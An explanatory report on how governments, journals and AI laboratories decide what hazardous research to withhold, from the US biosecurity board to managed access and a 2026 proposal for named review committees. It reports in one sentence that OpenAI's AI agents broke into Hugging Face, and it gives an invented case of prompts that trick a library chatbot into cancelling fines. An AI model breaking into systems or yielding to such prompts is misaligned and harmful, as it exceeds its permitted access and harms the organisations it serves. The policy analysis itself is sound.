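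After 2012 the board mostly worked on such policies. NIH's official page for the board, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, shows that the board advised on the gain-of-function research review that the government began in October 2014. In March 2023 the board proposed a new oversight system. Under its April 2024 charter, the board reviews policies and frameworks. The charter does not mention individual papers, although the health secretary can still give the board other tasks.

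The last assignment on the page was to recommend ways to reduce the risks from biological research done entirely on computers, including AI models that could help someone design a pathogen. It explicitly includes information hazards from such published work. But it refers to the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research, which is no longer in force.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers what steps the agency was taking to end or suspend such work. The policy that followed, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. When the government released it on 28 July, NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described it as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

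The new policy does not mention the biosecurity board, and it is unclear whether the board still legally exists. It survived the 2025 cuts to health advisory committees. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* counts 75 terminations among 273 committees that year and does not list the board as terminated or inactive.

However, the board's charter was due to expire in April 2026 unless the government renewed it. At the start of September, NIH's page still showed the old charter, with no notice of a renewal or closure. The charter cites a law that requires the government to have such a board, which is a reason to expect a renewal.

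Even if the board legally exists, it shows little sign of activity. The page lists five of a possible 25 voting members, and the most recent meeting it lists was on 21 November 2024. The board is expected to meet about three times a year under its charter, but the page lists only five meetings from 2020 to 2024. The list may be incomplete, since it omits the closed meeting of March 2012.

### The body that will review proposals

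Under the 2026 policy, a new independent body will review risky federally funded research. The U.S. Government set a 90-day deadline for creating it, which falls on 18 October 2026. Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields including microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics.

The policy addresses some of Osterholm's complaints. The new body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, although the policy does not specify whether the names will be public. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies must be able to contribute information. The body will also report each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. But these rules apply to the members, and Osterholm objected mainly to the people who spoke to them. Federal funding agencies will set up the new body, so the government will again choose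 who reviews research it might fund.

The new body will review projects before they begin. If a scientist thinks a proposal might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist and the employer must assess its risks and benefits and explain how they will prevent the dangerous outcome. The reviewers then advise the funding agency. They can also check up to a quarter of the proposals scientists have declared free of such risks. In a public health emergency, or when a project is critical to national security, officials can ask for an answer within 30 days.

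The executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous projects until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the review process. A scientist or institution that breaks the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also lets the funding agency influence publication from the start. A scientist's safety plan can include a promise to tell a journal about the research before submitting a paper, along with other limits on sharing information, and the agency can make the plan a condition of the grant. The scientist would then know about any such limits before producing the result, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka learned of the objections only after submitting their papers. But no one can anticipate every surprise when writing a plan, and the policy does not require the new body to review finished manuscripts.

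The government may no longer fund the kinds of experiment that the old board considered. Wain-Hobson, writing for a group that campaigns against risky virology, thinks the funding ban covers both the H5N1 experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 virus (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The policy's wording supports him fairly well, since it lists changes to how a virus spreads and the revival of extinct viruses. However, the ban applies only if an experiment also threatens serious consequences for society, and reviewers must weigh any contribution to vaccines or treatments against those consequences.

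The present ban works mainly through federal funding, so scientists with private or foreign money could still produce similar results. If one of them sent *Science* or *Nature* a paper like Fouchier's today, the policy would leave the editor to decide whether to seek a security review and whom to ask. The policy calls for an interagency group to consider further rules for private research.

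## Journals that call in outside reviewers, and managed access in 2025

Journal editors agreed in 2003 that they might sometimes have to turn down a paper for security reasons. That year the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) brought editors and scientists together at the US National Academy of Sciences, and they wrote a joint policy statement. Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015), describes the statement as an important influence on the field.

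*Dual dual-use research of concern* lists much the same principles. Papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, because national security also depends on independent checking. Editors should take fears of misuse seriously and set up a process for reviewing papers that raise them. If the likely harm of publication outweighs the benefit to society, editors should consider changing the paper or refusing it. Scientists should also be careful about what they reveal in seminars and online.

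These principles conflict when the danger lies in a paper's details, because removing those details also stops other scientists from repeating the work. The editors left each journal to design its own process for such cases.

### How a journal reviews a paper for security

Someone first has to notice the danger, and journals differ in who they rely on to do so. A working group of the US biosecurity board (NSABB, 2010) reported that *Nature*'s editors looked for it themselves and did not ask authors or referees to help. *Science* required both authors and referees to alert its editors. Science Editor, a magazine for people who run journals, reports that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) asked authors to flag their own work and warned them that it might consult security experts.

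ASM has one of the more elaborate systems. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how its 16 journals handle a manuscript:

1. Software searches the text for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on a US government list.
2. People also check the manuscript against a set of questions about possible misuse.
3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the manuscript.
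4. The editor-in-chief may send it on to a committee that includes current and former members of the biosecurity board.

A keyword search that can find a paper about anthrax will miss a danger in work that looks harmless. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) gives the example of Arthur Galston, a botany student whose 1943 thesis was on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Galston had not discussed military uses, so a reviewer would probably have approved the thesis.

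When reviewers find a concern, the editor can publish the paper unchanged, publish it with an editorial, ask the authors to explain its benefits and their safety precautions, ask them to remove details, or reject it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* (2018) observes that journals have almost always published gain-of-function papers in full, usually after asking for more information about safety and often with an editorial.

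NSABB found that no journal had a policy for papers that raised security concerns but failed on scientific grounds. An editor could therefore reject a dangerous paper for poor statistics, and the author could correct them and submit the paper to another journal whose editors did not know about the concern.

### How many journals had a policy

The best-known figures are about fifteen years old. David Resnik, a bioethicist at a US government research institute, and his colleagues sent a survey to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. According to Holtcamp, 155 replied. Of these, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years.

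The second figure depends on editors recognising dual-use research. One editor had reviewed papers that turned out to qualify but had never heard the term. Another seemed to think that a "dual-use policy" meant using two methods of peer review. Editors at journals that did not respond to the survey may have been even less familiar with the subject, in which case the true shares were lower.

A 2011 survey produced similar results. Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, summarised it for a National Academies committee. The survey covered 127 editors, who between them served about 292 journals. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and 11 said their journal had a written policy. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider security,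 and about a third accepted that national security might require some form of censorship.

There is little newer evidence. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, still say that only a minority of journals have written policies, but they cite these same surveys and a 2020 report of a WHO meeting. Gordon and colleagues' account of ASM is more recent but covers a single publisher with an unusual amount of expertise.

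### Why journal review comes late

Harris lists many ways a result can spread before its authors submit a paper, including grant proposals, emails, conference abstracts and websites. Authors may also post a preprint, a public version of the paper released before peer review. *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017) called on preprint websites to screen preprints as journals screen papers.

Nightingale reports that journal editors at an international meeting in 2008 were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and wanted review to begin when scientists first planned the research. Some journals had no access to security experts or too little money to review difficult papers. The editors agreed that an international advisory board could help them, and Harris lists such a board among the options for reform.

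Referees from the same field can't always judge how dangerous a paper is. Between 2004 and 2008, British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists on four continents and found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their work. Even a well-informed referee may lack relevant classified information. Holtcamp notes that neither the mousepox researchers nor their journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks. With it, they could have better judged how likely someone was to apply the method to smallpox.

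Harris also questions whether editors are neutral. She thinks they tend to see limits on publication as an attack on a basic principle of science, that researchers share results so others can check them. An outside reviewer might balance this tendency, but not one from the same field with the same reasons to want the paper published.

Musunuri and colleagues point out that a paper usually gets much more attention once a prestigious journal publishes it. A journal that refuses a paper may therefore still reduce the attention hazard, even when specialists have already seen the details. This would not help much if the refusal itself became news, as the dispute over the H5N1 papers did.

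### The botulinum toxin papers

The clearest example of a journal withholding information is from 2013, when the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left the gene sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin, often called toxin H, out of two papers. The editors agreed to this after consulting the authors and several US government agencies. According to Lewis and colleagues, the journal's stated reason was that nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against the new type.

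This gave the journal a sensible condition for releasing the sequence later, although the redaction made it harder to meet. Other laboratories later found that existing antitoxins did work, so the reason for withholding the sequence probably never applied.

The secrecy also gave the discoverers an advantage, whether or not they wanted one. In a commentary on the new tests, the microbiologist Paul Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, wrote that it was unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. When a journal lets authors withhold a sequence, it cannot easily tell whether their motive is caution or self-interest. The journal in this case could have asked an independent laboratory to test the toxin first, which would have dealt with both problems if the laboratory could keep the sequence secret.

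The US biosecurity board had dealt with a similar problem in November 2011, when the government asked it about a paper on an anthrax vaccine for guinea pigs. According to an NIH table that Harris attached to her statement, the board thought the findings, as written, might count as dual-use research of concern. But it also found serious flaws in the methods and interpretation, and concluded that the paper would probably raise no significant concern once the authors had corrected them. The journal *Vaccine* later published it.

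In both cases the science was weaker than it first appeared, and the danger was smaller. The H5N1 dispute was partly similar, since most of the board's members became less worried after Ron Fouchier clarified his results. A security reviewer should therefore check early whether a frightening result is correct. Ordinary referees can do much of this checking, but only if they see the details the authors want to withhold.

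### How often review has stopped a paper

Nobody has kept a full record of these reviews. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) describes the available figures as fragmentary and criticises Resnik and his colleagues for urging journals to adopt policies without finding out whether existing reviews had changed anything. The cases and counts below are the main ones reported.

| Who reviewed | Outcome | Source |
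|---|---|---|
| US biosecurity board, six manuscripts, 2005–2012 | All six appeared, two of them after the board had first advised redaction | Harris |
| ASM's 16 journals, up to 2023 | No rejections or redactions over dual-use concerns | Gordon and colleagues |
| 127 editors surveyed in 2011 | No refusals on biosecurity grounds alone | Nightingale |
| One unnamed journal, reported in 2008 | Two rejections, but one paper later appeared elsewhere | Nightingale |
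| *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, 2013 | Two papers appeared without a gene sequence | Harris |
| *PNAS*, 2005 | The journal published a paper after the US government asked it not to | Holtcamp |

The unnamed journal rejected two papers. One modelled anthrax attacks. The other was about making smallpox harder to detect, and its author refused to change it to the editor's satisfaction and published it in another journal. As of 2016, Harris knew of no other rejections, so on this evidence security review had kept at most one whole paper out of print.

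The true number of papers that reviewers changed is probably higher. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) states that editors had persuaded authors to redact or modify details on several occasions. A quiet redaction would not usually attract attention, so outsiders are more likely to hear about disputes that ended in publication.

This also affects how to read Musunuri and colleagues' list of prominent controversies. Four ended in publication: the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, the H5N1 papers, a similar experiment on H7N1 bird flu, and the synthesis of horsepox. But the researchers also mention the botulinum redaction and the two rejected papers, and they do not treat their list as a sample for calculating how often reviewers say no.

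### Weak review or rare danger

A journal that never refuses a paper might have careless reviewers, or it might receive nothing dangerous enough to refuse. Holtcamp describes two studies that offer some evidence that dangerous research is rare. In one, government researchers read 3,444 progress reports submitted to NIH in 2009 and, in a first screening, flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. In the other, researchers examined 734 registration documents that NIH's biosafety committee had received between 2004 and 2008. They first flagged 1.6% as possible dual-use research of concern, but after a closer look concluded that none of the work could readily be used to harm the public.

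The reviewers found no dangerous projects among 734, but this is compatible with a rate of up to about four in every 1,000, assuming that the sample was typical and the reviewers recognised danger when they saw it. If 0.4% of projects were dangerous, a sample of this size would still contain none about 5% of the time. At that rate, a field that produced 10,000 such projects would include about 40 dangerous ones, but most journals would refuse very few papers.

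Some authors may also decide not to submit a dangerous paper because they expect trouble. If so, a policy could have an effect without leading to any rejections. Nobody appears to have measured this.

Most of the evidence that review is weak comes from cases in which someone did see a danger. In 2005 *PNAS* received a paper on how terrorists might poison the American milk supply. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish it, but the editors went ahead, arguing in an editorial that people should know about the danger and that open research makes the public safer. The government could not stop the paper by asking, but the editors may have been right, since a warning to the dairy industry might have prevented an attack.

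The H5N1 papers are better evidence of weakness. All 23 board members who took part in the first vote wanted to redact them, according to Holtcamp, so the reviewers did identify the hazard. *Science* agreed to the redactions on the condition that the government write a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. But Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "no agency was willing to take it on".

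*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* blames the 1985 directive on fundamental research for leaving editors no middle course. Editors who cannot classify papers or share details selectively will probably publish many that they would have preferred to redact, even with better reviewers.

Dangerous content is therefore probably rare in ordinary papers, which explains most of the record. In the few serious cases, having few options seems to have mattered more than failing to notice the danger. The horsepox paper is harder to classify because news reports had already spread the idea, so refusing to publish it would have hidden mainly the details.

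*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) is more critical. It argues that biosecurity reviews do not adequately prevent misuse, partly because journals hardly ever reject papers because of them. It recommends that more journals bring in experts from other fields and publish the reviewers' comments with each paper. A low rejection rate is weak evidence by itself, for the reasons above, but published comments would show whether reviewers had considered a danger and why they had dismissed it. Journals would have to edit these comments, because a detailed account of how someone could misuse a paper would be an attention hazard.

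Editors at the 2008 meeting suggested an online database of past decisions. It would be most useful if it included papers that editors had changed or rejected, but an attacker would also most want to read those entries.

### The 2025 arrangement for managed access

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper with the kind of sharing system that the H5N1 papers had lacked. A team led by Microsoft had found that AI tools for designing proteins could help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the researchers worked in confidence with DNA companies and other organisations for ten months to improve the screening, and published only after companies had widely adopted the improvements.

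The improvements reduced the danger, but the team still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted some of it withheld.

At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that worked with Microsoft, had already described how hard it was to get the project's reviewers to agree. Their opinions depended heavily on how much risk each was willing to accept. The authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied, which in effect gave each one a veto, so the most cautious tended to have the most influence.

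Nick Sofroniew had a different experience at EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins. The company asked outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones, and the reviewers reached agreement fairly easily. The narrower question may have helped, but it could also lead reviewers to overlook dangers still some years away. Diggans added that nobody could properly test who was right, because that would mean making the proteins and seeing whether they worked as weapons.

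For the *Science* paper, the authors published the main findings and placed the sensitive data and software with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Someone who wants access has to go through these steps:

1. The applicant tells IBBIS their name, their affiliation and what they plan to do with the material.
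2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. A successful applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS then provides the data or software.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storing the material and running the programme permanently. The arrangement allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous. If IBBIS cannot continue, another trusted organisation is to take over. These details matter because the material may need to stay secret after the people who agreed to withhold it are gone, and a journal that has published a redacted paper may not want to spend decades answering requests for the rest.

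The IBBIS committee judges applicants for access and does not review papers. The researchers decided what to withhold after consulting others, and the editors of *Science* accepted their plan. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

Managed access would have been useful in the botulinum case. Vetted laboratories could have received the sequence, tested the claim and perhaps corrected it sooner, without the sequence being made public in a database. Managed access would have been harder to apply to the H5N1 papers, because health officials in many countries needed the details quickly, and some of their governments might have objected to a private foreign organisation deciding who could have them.

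Governments could make these decisions through export licences instead. Harris expected scientists to dislike putting redacted details under the export rules that had complicated the H5N1 case, but she thought licensing would be an orderly legal way to decide who should receive the information. Licensing would also give the decision to one country's officials, while IBBIS can apply the same rules to applicants everywhere.

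Cost is likely to limit how many authors follow Microsoft's example. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the workshop that managed access would be too expensive for independent academics and small companies, and she wanted governments to help. Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors who handled the Microsoft paper, said access rules should also be fair to scientists with fewer resources and suggested consulting them when designing the rules. A researcher at a little-known university may find it harder to convince a committee that they are legitimate, even if their work would help defend against the danger.

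A journal can also require managed access only from people who want to publish in it. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many developers of biological AI tools post their models and results on their own websites. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a separate system for such tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes how developers would set the conditions of access according to a tool's risk, whether or not a paper about it is submitted to a journal.

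## AI research: in-house publication policies and a 2026 proposal for named committees

AI researchers can publish without a journal, so their employers usually decide what to release, and a few employers have published their rules. A July 2026 preprint proposed instead that a small committee with named members should have to justify anything that AI safety researchers withheld.

### How AI groups wrote their own rules

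In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems act as people want, decided to keep most of its results secret. According to *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a result would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

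MIRI worried mainly that its work might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which results would do so. It compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors but does not make computers faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory cannot recognise a photograph of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A theory of safe AI might turn out like either, and it could take years to find out which.

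MIRI also expected secrecy to help its researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and they thought more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues and assess its danger only before publication. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems.

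In 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for a publication policy that different groups could share. She thought it unreasonable to make each researcher work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Some organisations might have had internal rules, but she knew of no coordination between them. Without coordination, organisations face the unilateralist's curse just as individuals do.

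Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, published a much more detailed policy in 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. The policy classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with certain groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anybody.

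An appointed coordinator, initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, had access to every secret. Anyone could ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could show that the case was too complicated to accept immediately. But making a private project public required the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom the company was still recruiting when it published the policy.

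Conjecture defended this caution by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. But requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto. In the voting model based on Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, a five-person project would block more than half of moderately beneficial results before the outsiders voted.

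Neither MIRI nor Conjecture proposed a standing committee. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) came closer in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggesting that an AI company's ethics board could write the company's information hazard policy and review particular publications. The board would work like an institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects. It could assess a paper's risks itself, check an assessment by the company's staff, or ask outsiders for one.

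How much a board would help depends on whether it has enough expertise and time, and whether the company has to obey it. Schuett and colleagues report that DeepMind's internal review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon resigned after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A board can also do harm if other staff rely on it to catch every danger and check less carefully themselves.

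### Who approves publication at the large laboratories

Schuett and colleagues expected most AI companies to have information hazard policies like Conjecture's but to keep them private. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from short public statements and staff who talk to journalists.

Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before releasing it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes the factors Google considered, including the scale of the benefits and harms and how unusual the work was. By 2023, Google also let its researchers publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a *Washington Post* story relayed in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

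OpenAI became more secretive at about the same time, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever cited safety, telling an interviewer that sharing research openly had been wrong because AI would eventually become extremely powerful. The two companies were close competitors, so secrecy also helped OpenAI commercially, whatever Sutskever's motives.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules again. Sada El-Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Egyptian account of the story, says that seven current and former researchers described a stricter review in which several people had to approve a paper and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. According to ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers.

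The same reports describe two papers that DeepMind held back. One found that DeepMind's Gemini model was less capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, a result that was embarrassing for the company but hardly an information hazard. The other described security flaws in ChatGPT, and staff said the company feared that OpenAI would see it as an attack. DeepMind said it publishes such papers after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. Either motive would justify delaying the second paper, so an outsider could not tell from the delay alone which one was behind it.

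By 2026 the companies were also negotiating over what other people could publish about their models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators, who test AI systems for dangers, should be free to publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control over the evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

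Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it has made major cuts. One person with knowledge of past dealings said readers may need information that a company regards as a trade secret to judge a model's risk.

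In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays further details from Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the incident and removed non-public data. The researchers maintained that their main conclusions had survived.

Employees who think their company is hiding a danger may also hesitate to speak. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from ever criticising the company. In November 2026 Google said the ban no longer applied to new employees after they leave, but existing contracts remained unchanged. British law overrides such clauses when a worker reports certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One employee thought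 the clause would intimidate people even if no court would enforce it.

Whittlestone and Ovadya argued in 2019 that AI research needed established procedures for these decisions, so that laboratories could not cite possible misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They left the design to others.

### Navaie's ladder and committee

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 preprint by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, contains one of the most specific committee designs so far. Navaie argues that claims about AI safety need unusually strong evidence, because a rare failure could be catastrophic and a system might hide its faults during testing. Outsiders can check this evidence only if they can see it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim.

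His code of practice therefore makes release the default. Researchers would publicly register their plans in advance and release their code, data and models, except where they had documented a reason not to. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, in which companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. He proposes four levels of disclosure:

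| Level | What others receive |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the method of evaluation and the overall results |
| L1: public with redactions | The public material, without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material goes to vetted outsiders who want to repeat the work or look for flaws |
| L3: delayed release | The public learns immediately that researchers are withholding something and why, and receives it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists |

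An "infohazard review committee" meets whenever researchers want to restrict something. It has at least three members: the lead investigator, a safety reviewer who has no connection with the study, and an outside expert in the subject. They complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. *Threat model*: who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. *Plausibility and harm*: how believable this misuse is, and how much damage to expect.
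3. *Mitigation*: whether redaction, summarising the data or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. *Disclosure level*: which of the four levels applies.
5. *Re-evaluation*: a date or condition for considering wider release.

A public log then records the level, the re-evaluation date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. The names also appear in the published paper. Navaie wants named individuals, not just an institution, to answer for each decision, so that critics have someone to challenge.

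The requirements become stricter as more people rely on a study. Exploratory work and ordinary research claims need only the basic committee. A claim that some method makes catastrophic or deceptive failures less likely needs a named reviewer from outside the organisation. If a company or government will use a claim to justify deploying a system or making policy, a permanent body must review the restriction and keep minutes. The body's chair must also attest that the members completed the form in good faith.

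### An invented case

Suppose a university team is studying a chatbot that answers questions for public libraries. The team finds 40 ways of wording a request that get the chatbot to cancel an overdue fine, and a training method that stops most of them from working. It wants to publish the method and results but keep the 40 wordings secret.

The committee consists of the lead investigator, a safety researcher from another department and a library software specialist from outside the university. They fill in the form as follows:

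1. Borrowers who owe money could copy the wordings. They would need no technical skill, and 300 libraries use the chatbot.
2. Some borrowers would almost certainly try it. If each library lost £50 a week for the eight weeks that the supplier needs to fix the chatbot, the total loss would be £120,000.
3. The paper can describe the types of request, such as pretending to be a librarian, without quoting any. The supplier and two other research groups can have the full list if they agree not to share it.
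4. The wordings are L2. Everything else is L0.
5. The committee will reconsider on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the supplier fixes the chatbot.

The log entry shows the level, the date, the words "test requests" and three names. A borrower who reads it learns that the chatbot has a weakness but not how to exploit it.

If the investigator had left the fifth part blank because she did not know how long the repair would take, the committee would have had a reason to refuse the restriction. Even if its members agreed that publication would cost libraries money, they should insist on a date or condition for ending it. This rule makes it hard for researchers to withhold something indefinitely just because nobody thought about when to release it.

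Now suppose that in January a rival group finds all 40 wordings on a web forum. The group can challenge the restriction through the study's public page for reporting errors. At least half of the appeal committee's members must be new, so a committee of three would need at least two new members. Navaie also allows challenges to a committee that was not independent enough, or to a restriction that is still in force after its re-evaluation date.

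### A default of release and a default of waiting

Navaie puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to withhold something. Conjecture put it on anyone who refused a request for secrecy, and MIRI kept results secret until someone decided otherwise. Under the 2018 forum proposal, the committee would consider the broader question of whether the author should publish the idea at all, and the author would be expected to wait for an answer.

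The default matters most when the evidence is poor. A researcher who has just found something alarming may have little idea who could use it or how much harm they could do. Under Navaie's rules, such gaps in the threat model count against secrecy, whereas under a default of waiting they delay publication. Since a release can't be reversed, waiting is safer for a result that might enable a catastrophe.

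But secrecy can also be dangerous in AI safety. If a company withholds the tests behind a safety claim, people may trust a system that they should not. Companies also have commercial reasons to exaggerate hazards, and they could do so without consequence if the default were to wait. Navaie's default is therefore better suited to ordinary safety research, where most of the material is probably harmless. A short automatic delay would make it safer, so that researchers could hold back alarming material while they completed the form.

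His committee also reviews only cases where somebody wants a restriction. An author who wrongly thinks a result is harmless can publish it without review, so the design does little about the unilateralist's curse. The ethics board that Schuett and colleagues describe could catch such a mistake, because it could review publications whose authors had not asked for secrecy.

Navaie borrows some features of institutional review boards, such as permanent members and minutes, but reverses their default. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, explain that these boards decide by risk whether a proposal is exempt, needs a quick review or needs a full one. A board can also suspend research it has already approved. A similar sorting step would let Navaie's committee briefly review work that nobody had proposed to restrict.

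### The investigator and the company as judges

The lead investigator helps to judge her own paper. She is more likely to be biased towards secrecy than towards publication (the usual worry), since an author who wanted to publish everything would not normally ask for a restriction. She might favour secrecy because she or her employer wants to stay ahead of competitors.

The effect depends on how many members must sign, which Navaie does not specify. In the voting model, if two of three signatures are enough to restrict a result, an impartial committee wrongly restricts a moderately beneficial one 6.8% of the time. If the investigator always signs, this rises to 29.2%, because only one of the other two has to make a mistake.

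Requiring all three signatures reduces the figure to 2.5%, even with a biased investigator. But a moderately harmful result would then escape restriction 29.2% of the time, because either of the other two signatories could block the restriction by mistake. It would be simpler for the investigator to explain the work and answer questions while three other people decided. She would also have to stay off the appeal committee, which the current rules would let her join as long as at least half the members were new.

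A company's own safety team can also take the place of the outside expert when the relevant knowledge is proprietary. The independent reviewer must have no connection to the study but apparently may work for the company. A committee for exploratory work or an ordinary research claim could therefore consist entirely of the company's employees.

Navaie limits this by requiring an outsider for claims about preventing catastrophic or deceptive failures. However, his categories are based on how much people will rely on a safety claim, not on how dangerous the withheld information is. An early theoretical paper might make no claim about any real system and still contain an idea that helps someone build a much more powerful one. Such a paper would get the weakest committee, though it is the kind of work MIRI worried about. The choice of reviewers should also depend on the hazard.

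The proposal is also unclear about trade secrets. Navaie intends the four levels to protect legitimate commercial secrets and prevent misuse, but the form covers only misuse. A company withholding model weights for purely commercial reasons could not honestly complete the first two parts. It would have to publish the weights, ignore the procedure or invent a hazard. A separate category for commercial restrictions would remove the temptation to invent one and let readers of the log see how often material was actually withheld for safety.

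### What the public log gives away

Readers of even a brief log entry learn that something dangerous exists and roughly what kind of thing it is. This hardly matters for the library chatbot, because the danger lies in the exact wordings, but it matters much more for an idea hazard. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks the forms in which researchers can share work, from a mere idea through pseudocode and training data to a finished product. Navaie's levels control the later forms well, but none of them keeps the existence of a restriction secret.

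Under Conjecture's policy, by contrast, nobody outside a secret project would ideally know how many such projects existed. The policy even treated the company's interest in a published technique as sensitive, because that interest could draw attention to the technique.

Navaie describes the contents of the log twice. The shorter description lists the level, date, kinds of material and signatures, and the longer one adds the reason for the restriction and who has access. The shorter version is better because publishing a list of people who hold the material would help a thief decide whom to target. The committee could also describe the material in very broad terms, though this would make it harder for outsiders to argue that the restriction was unnecessary.

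Some publicity may be necessary. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that the remedies for different hazards can conflict. Researchers who find a way to imitate people's voices might avoid telling journalists how criminals could use it, but telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried. A log entry is useful if it prompts someone to build a defence. If only a few people could build one, the private warning that Lewis recommended would work just as well.

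The log might also help with what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem, in which two harmless pieces of research become dangerous when someone combines them. Navaie's basic committee considers one restriction at a time, so it could easily miss such a combination. A permanent body that had read the earlier cases would have a better chance of noticing it, but Navaie requires one only for claims that will be used to justify deployment or policy.

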